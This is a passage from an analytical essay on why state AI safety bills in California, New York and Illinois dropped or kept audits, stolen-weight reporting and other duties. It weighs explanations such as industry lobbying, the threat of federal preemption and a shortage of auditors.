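It is much harder to show that lobbying had an effect than to show that it took place. CalMatters (2025) counts an organization's opposition as successful if the bill fails in the legislature. By that measure, everyone who lobbied against SB 1047 was unsuccessful, because the legislature passed the bill before the governor vetoed it.

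The best evidence that opposition had an effect comes from officials. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes the September cuts to "opposition concerns" and lists the audit first among them. Gounardes said that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating with Hochul. Trump reportedly postponed his May 2026 order after calls from technology executives.

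When the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote again after the September amendments, they thanked Wiener for requiring less detail in safety frameworks, a change that Gizmodo, citing Politico, partly attributes to the industry. The trade groups still wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before a fine, and permission to leave out trade secrets without explaining the redactions, but the final law included neither.

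They also objected to the revenue test, whose threshold the amendments had just raised, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model too. This does not fit the simplest version of the industry explanation, in which all companies want the same thing. A revenue test exempts startups, which benefits their investors, while Google and Meta remain covered.

New York's rewrite is also a poor match. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul, but this source had only read her edits and was guessing. Hochul wasn't following public opinion, since 84% of New Yorkers supported the act in polls and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators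 received were in favor.

Industry pressure probably explains why the state texts became weaker, but it is a much less reliable guide to which words changed.

### The threat of federal preemption

States that expect the federal government to override their laws might copy one another and remove whatever makes their own law stand out. Federal preemption was a real threat by early 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the White House to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). That summer, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the ban 99–1. They then tried and failed to add a ten-year ban to the annual defense bill.

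Akerman, a law firm, reports that the task force created by Trump's December 2025 order is looking for cases to join and that Commerce officials have suggested withholding broadband money from states that regulate AI.

Colorado shows how such pressure might work. Its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination covered ordinary uses of AI such as hiring, not catastrophic risks. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the federal government joined the case, and the state repealed the law before it took effect and passed a smaller one. But Akerman notes that Colorado's governor had doubts from the start and that the state's retreat from the law was well under way before the lawsuit, so the state might have repealed it anyway.

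Congress has not passed a preemption law. The House and Senate drafts of 2026 are still only proposals.

Hochul's rewrite is the best fit. She proposed it just as Trump was preparing his order, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had suggested that coordinated state laws might better withstand a federal challenge.

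However, a draft of Trump's order targeted California's SB 53, calling it a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic. Copying SB 53 would have answered the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules, but it would not have protected New York from an administration that disliked SB 53 too.

In the other states, the timing doesn't fit federal pressure as the explanation. California's legislators cut duties from SB 53 about two months after the Senate rejected the ban, when the threat from Congress had receded. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, when Trump's order was in force and the House proposal was a month old.

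None of the three sponsors gave preemption as a reason for cutting a duty. Wiener said that a president "can't nullify state law by executive order". Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, thinks state laws make Congress more likely to act. Gounardes blamed investors and said that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

### Flaws in the duties

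If lawmakers dropped a duty because it was badly designed, people with no money at stake should have made the same complaint as the companies. Some did so about the ban on dangerous releases. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how New York's attorney general interpreted the word "reasonable". California's Assembly committee had raised a different problem with SB 1047's ban, the risk from modified copies of a model. Both problems were real, but lawmakers could have fixed the one with "reasonable" without giving up the ban.

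New York's whistleblower section may be another example. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that Bores's office said state labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in that section. Bores wrote the RAISE Act and had no reason to weaken it, so his office's explanation deserves some weight. California's trade groups made a similar argument against SB 53's whistleblower rules.

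For stolen model weights, however, the experts without a commercial interest wanted to keep the reporting duty that lawmakers removed. California and New York both stopped requiring developers to report a theft unless someone dies or is injured. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that any theft of weights should be a "huge, huge red flag". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained that a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Gounardes had written the RAISE Act to cover thefts that had not yet hurt anyone, because he saw California's version as a loophole.

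### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

A shortage of auditors is a reason to postpone audits or study their feasibility first, and several lawmakers did so. California's Assembly committee set a 2030 start date for audits, and the EU's drafters excused companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Virginia and Connecticut told state agencies to study whether independent verification was feasible, and CCIA urged Illinois to do the same.

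California's legislators deleted an audit requirement that was more than four years away. That left plenty of time to train auditors, so a shortage of them did not make the deletion necessary.

The shortage of auditors was real, and part of it remains. Akerman wrote in 2026 that AI safety auditing lacked widely recognized certification or licensing. Illinois lawmakers looked into who could do the work, and Didech concluded that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms were capable of it, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, expects companies to be able to use the "Big Four" accounting firms or research groups such as METR and Transluce. Accounting firms presumably know more than METR about checking whether a company followed its own procedures,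 but less about models.

A shortage of auditors also can't explain most of the other dropped or weakened requirements. The states didn't need auditors to collect a $10 million fine or to receive a report of stolen model weights.

### Disclosure before rules

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by nearly 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers who regulate a new technology. Rules based on thin evidence may not work, but a government that waits for better evidence may act too late. SB 53's supporters wanted disclosure first and stricter rules later.

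Lawmakers who followed this approach would drop bans and technical requirements but keep every duty that produces information. Wiener's July 2025 version of SB 53 comes close, especially after the Assembly committee added audits.

The evidence-first view explains what Wiener left out of his new bill much better than it explains why legislators cut sources of evidence, such as the audits, from it two months later in September. The committee's analysis from that month draws a comparison with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. That history is a good argument for disclosure, but an even better one for letting an outsider check what a company discloses.

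### Why did audits pass in Illinois?

If one of the six explanations explains why California and New York dropped audits, Illinois should have differed from them in some way relevant to that explanation.

| Explanation | What should have been different in Illinois | Was it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | A different party in power | No, Democrats governed all three states |
| Industry pressure | Less opposition from companies | Partly: OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but trade groups opposed it |
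| Federal preemption | A weaker threat from Washington | No, the threat had grown |
| Flawed duty | A better-designed audit | Partly: it was narrower than New York's but much like California's |
| Missing capacity | More auditors and agreed standards | Partly: lawmakers had found firms that could do the work, but there were still no agreed standards |
| Evidence first | Better evidence of danger | Yes, Anthropic's Mythos had shown unusually strong hacking abilities |

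The companies' positions had changed the most. In 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. It also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode AI for all his documents about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before it passed, and its letter of support describes the version of the bill without the audit. Anthropic had spoken favorably of audits in 2024, so the letter doesn't show that it opposed them. But no large developer was publicly defending the audit when legislators deleted it.

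OpenAI then quickly changed course. In April 2026 it backed the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes, an approach that the law professor Gabriel Weil called "pretty indefensible" in an interview with Fortune (2026). By late May it had endorsed SB 315. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company's blanket support for the liability bill had been an oversight and that it had never supported its liability shield. His account is hard to reconcile with the April statement in which an OpenAI spokesperson praised the bill's approach.

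One plausible reason for the change is that OpenAI had failed to get what it wanted from Congress. Lehane calls the company's newer strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. A company that mainly wants uniform rules gives up little by accepting an annual check of its own promises. If this is right, the failure of preemption in 2025 helped bring audits back in 2026.

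The bill's terms may also partly explain the companies' support. Illinois lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, ruled out private lawsuits under the act, and added protections for confidential information. Capitol News Illinois reports that some of the amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. OpenAI and Anthropic might have opposed a stricter audit.

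The governors also differed. On the day SB 315 passed, Pritzker announced that he would sign it. Newsom had already vetoed one bill that required audits, and his office took part in discussions before the September amendments to SB 53. Wiener had reason to avoid a second veto, even though Newsom's message on the first veto had not mentioned audits.

The evidence that industry pressure caused the change is weakest in New York. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights blames the loss of the audit requirement on months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. But legislators had removed it by 9 June 2025, when the American Innovators Network had barely begun its ads and Leading the Future did not yet exist. Companies had seen drafts since 2024, however, and could have objected in private. MultiState mentions concerns about the audit's cost and effectiveness but not who raised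 them. The clause would also have made audits compulsory almost immediately, and that flaw explains its removal at least as well as industry pressure does.

The evidence of danger had also changed by 2026, and Didech alluded to Mythos when Pritzker signed the bill. There are only three states to compare, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Massachusetts may soon provide another case, because OpenAI supports the audits in a bill there. If legislators delete them anyway, industry pressure will look less important than it does now.

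### What the public record leaves out

The most useful documents are not public. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for records of his contacts with the industry while SB 53 was being written, and he did not respond. Legislative officials refused to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence in California's Legislative Open Records Act. In an interview four days after the final vote, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. Lobbying reports don't show these contacts either, because California doesn't require lobbyists to disclose which offices or staff they met.

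New York's negotiations were just as private. The governor and the sponsors do not have to publish the drafts they exchange over a chapter amendment, and the public knows about Hochul's first proposal mainly because people who had read it talked to reporters.

This matters most for the California audit. A company might have demanded that the audit requirement be removed, Newsom's office might have asked for the removal, or Wiener might have dropped the requirement because he expected a veto. Each would have led to the same deletion on 5 September or a few days before. An email requesting the change would settle the question better than any of the spending figures.
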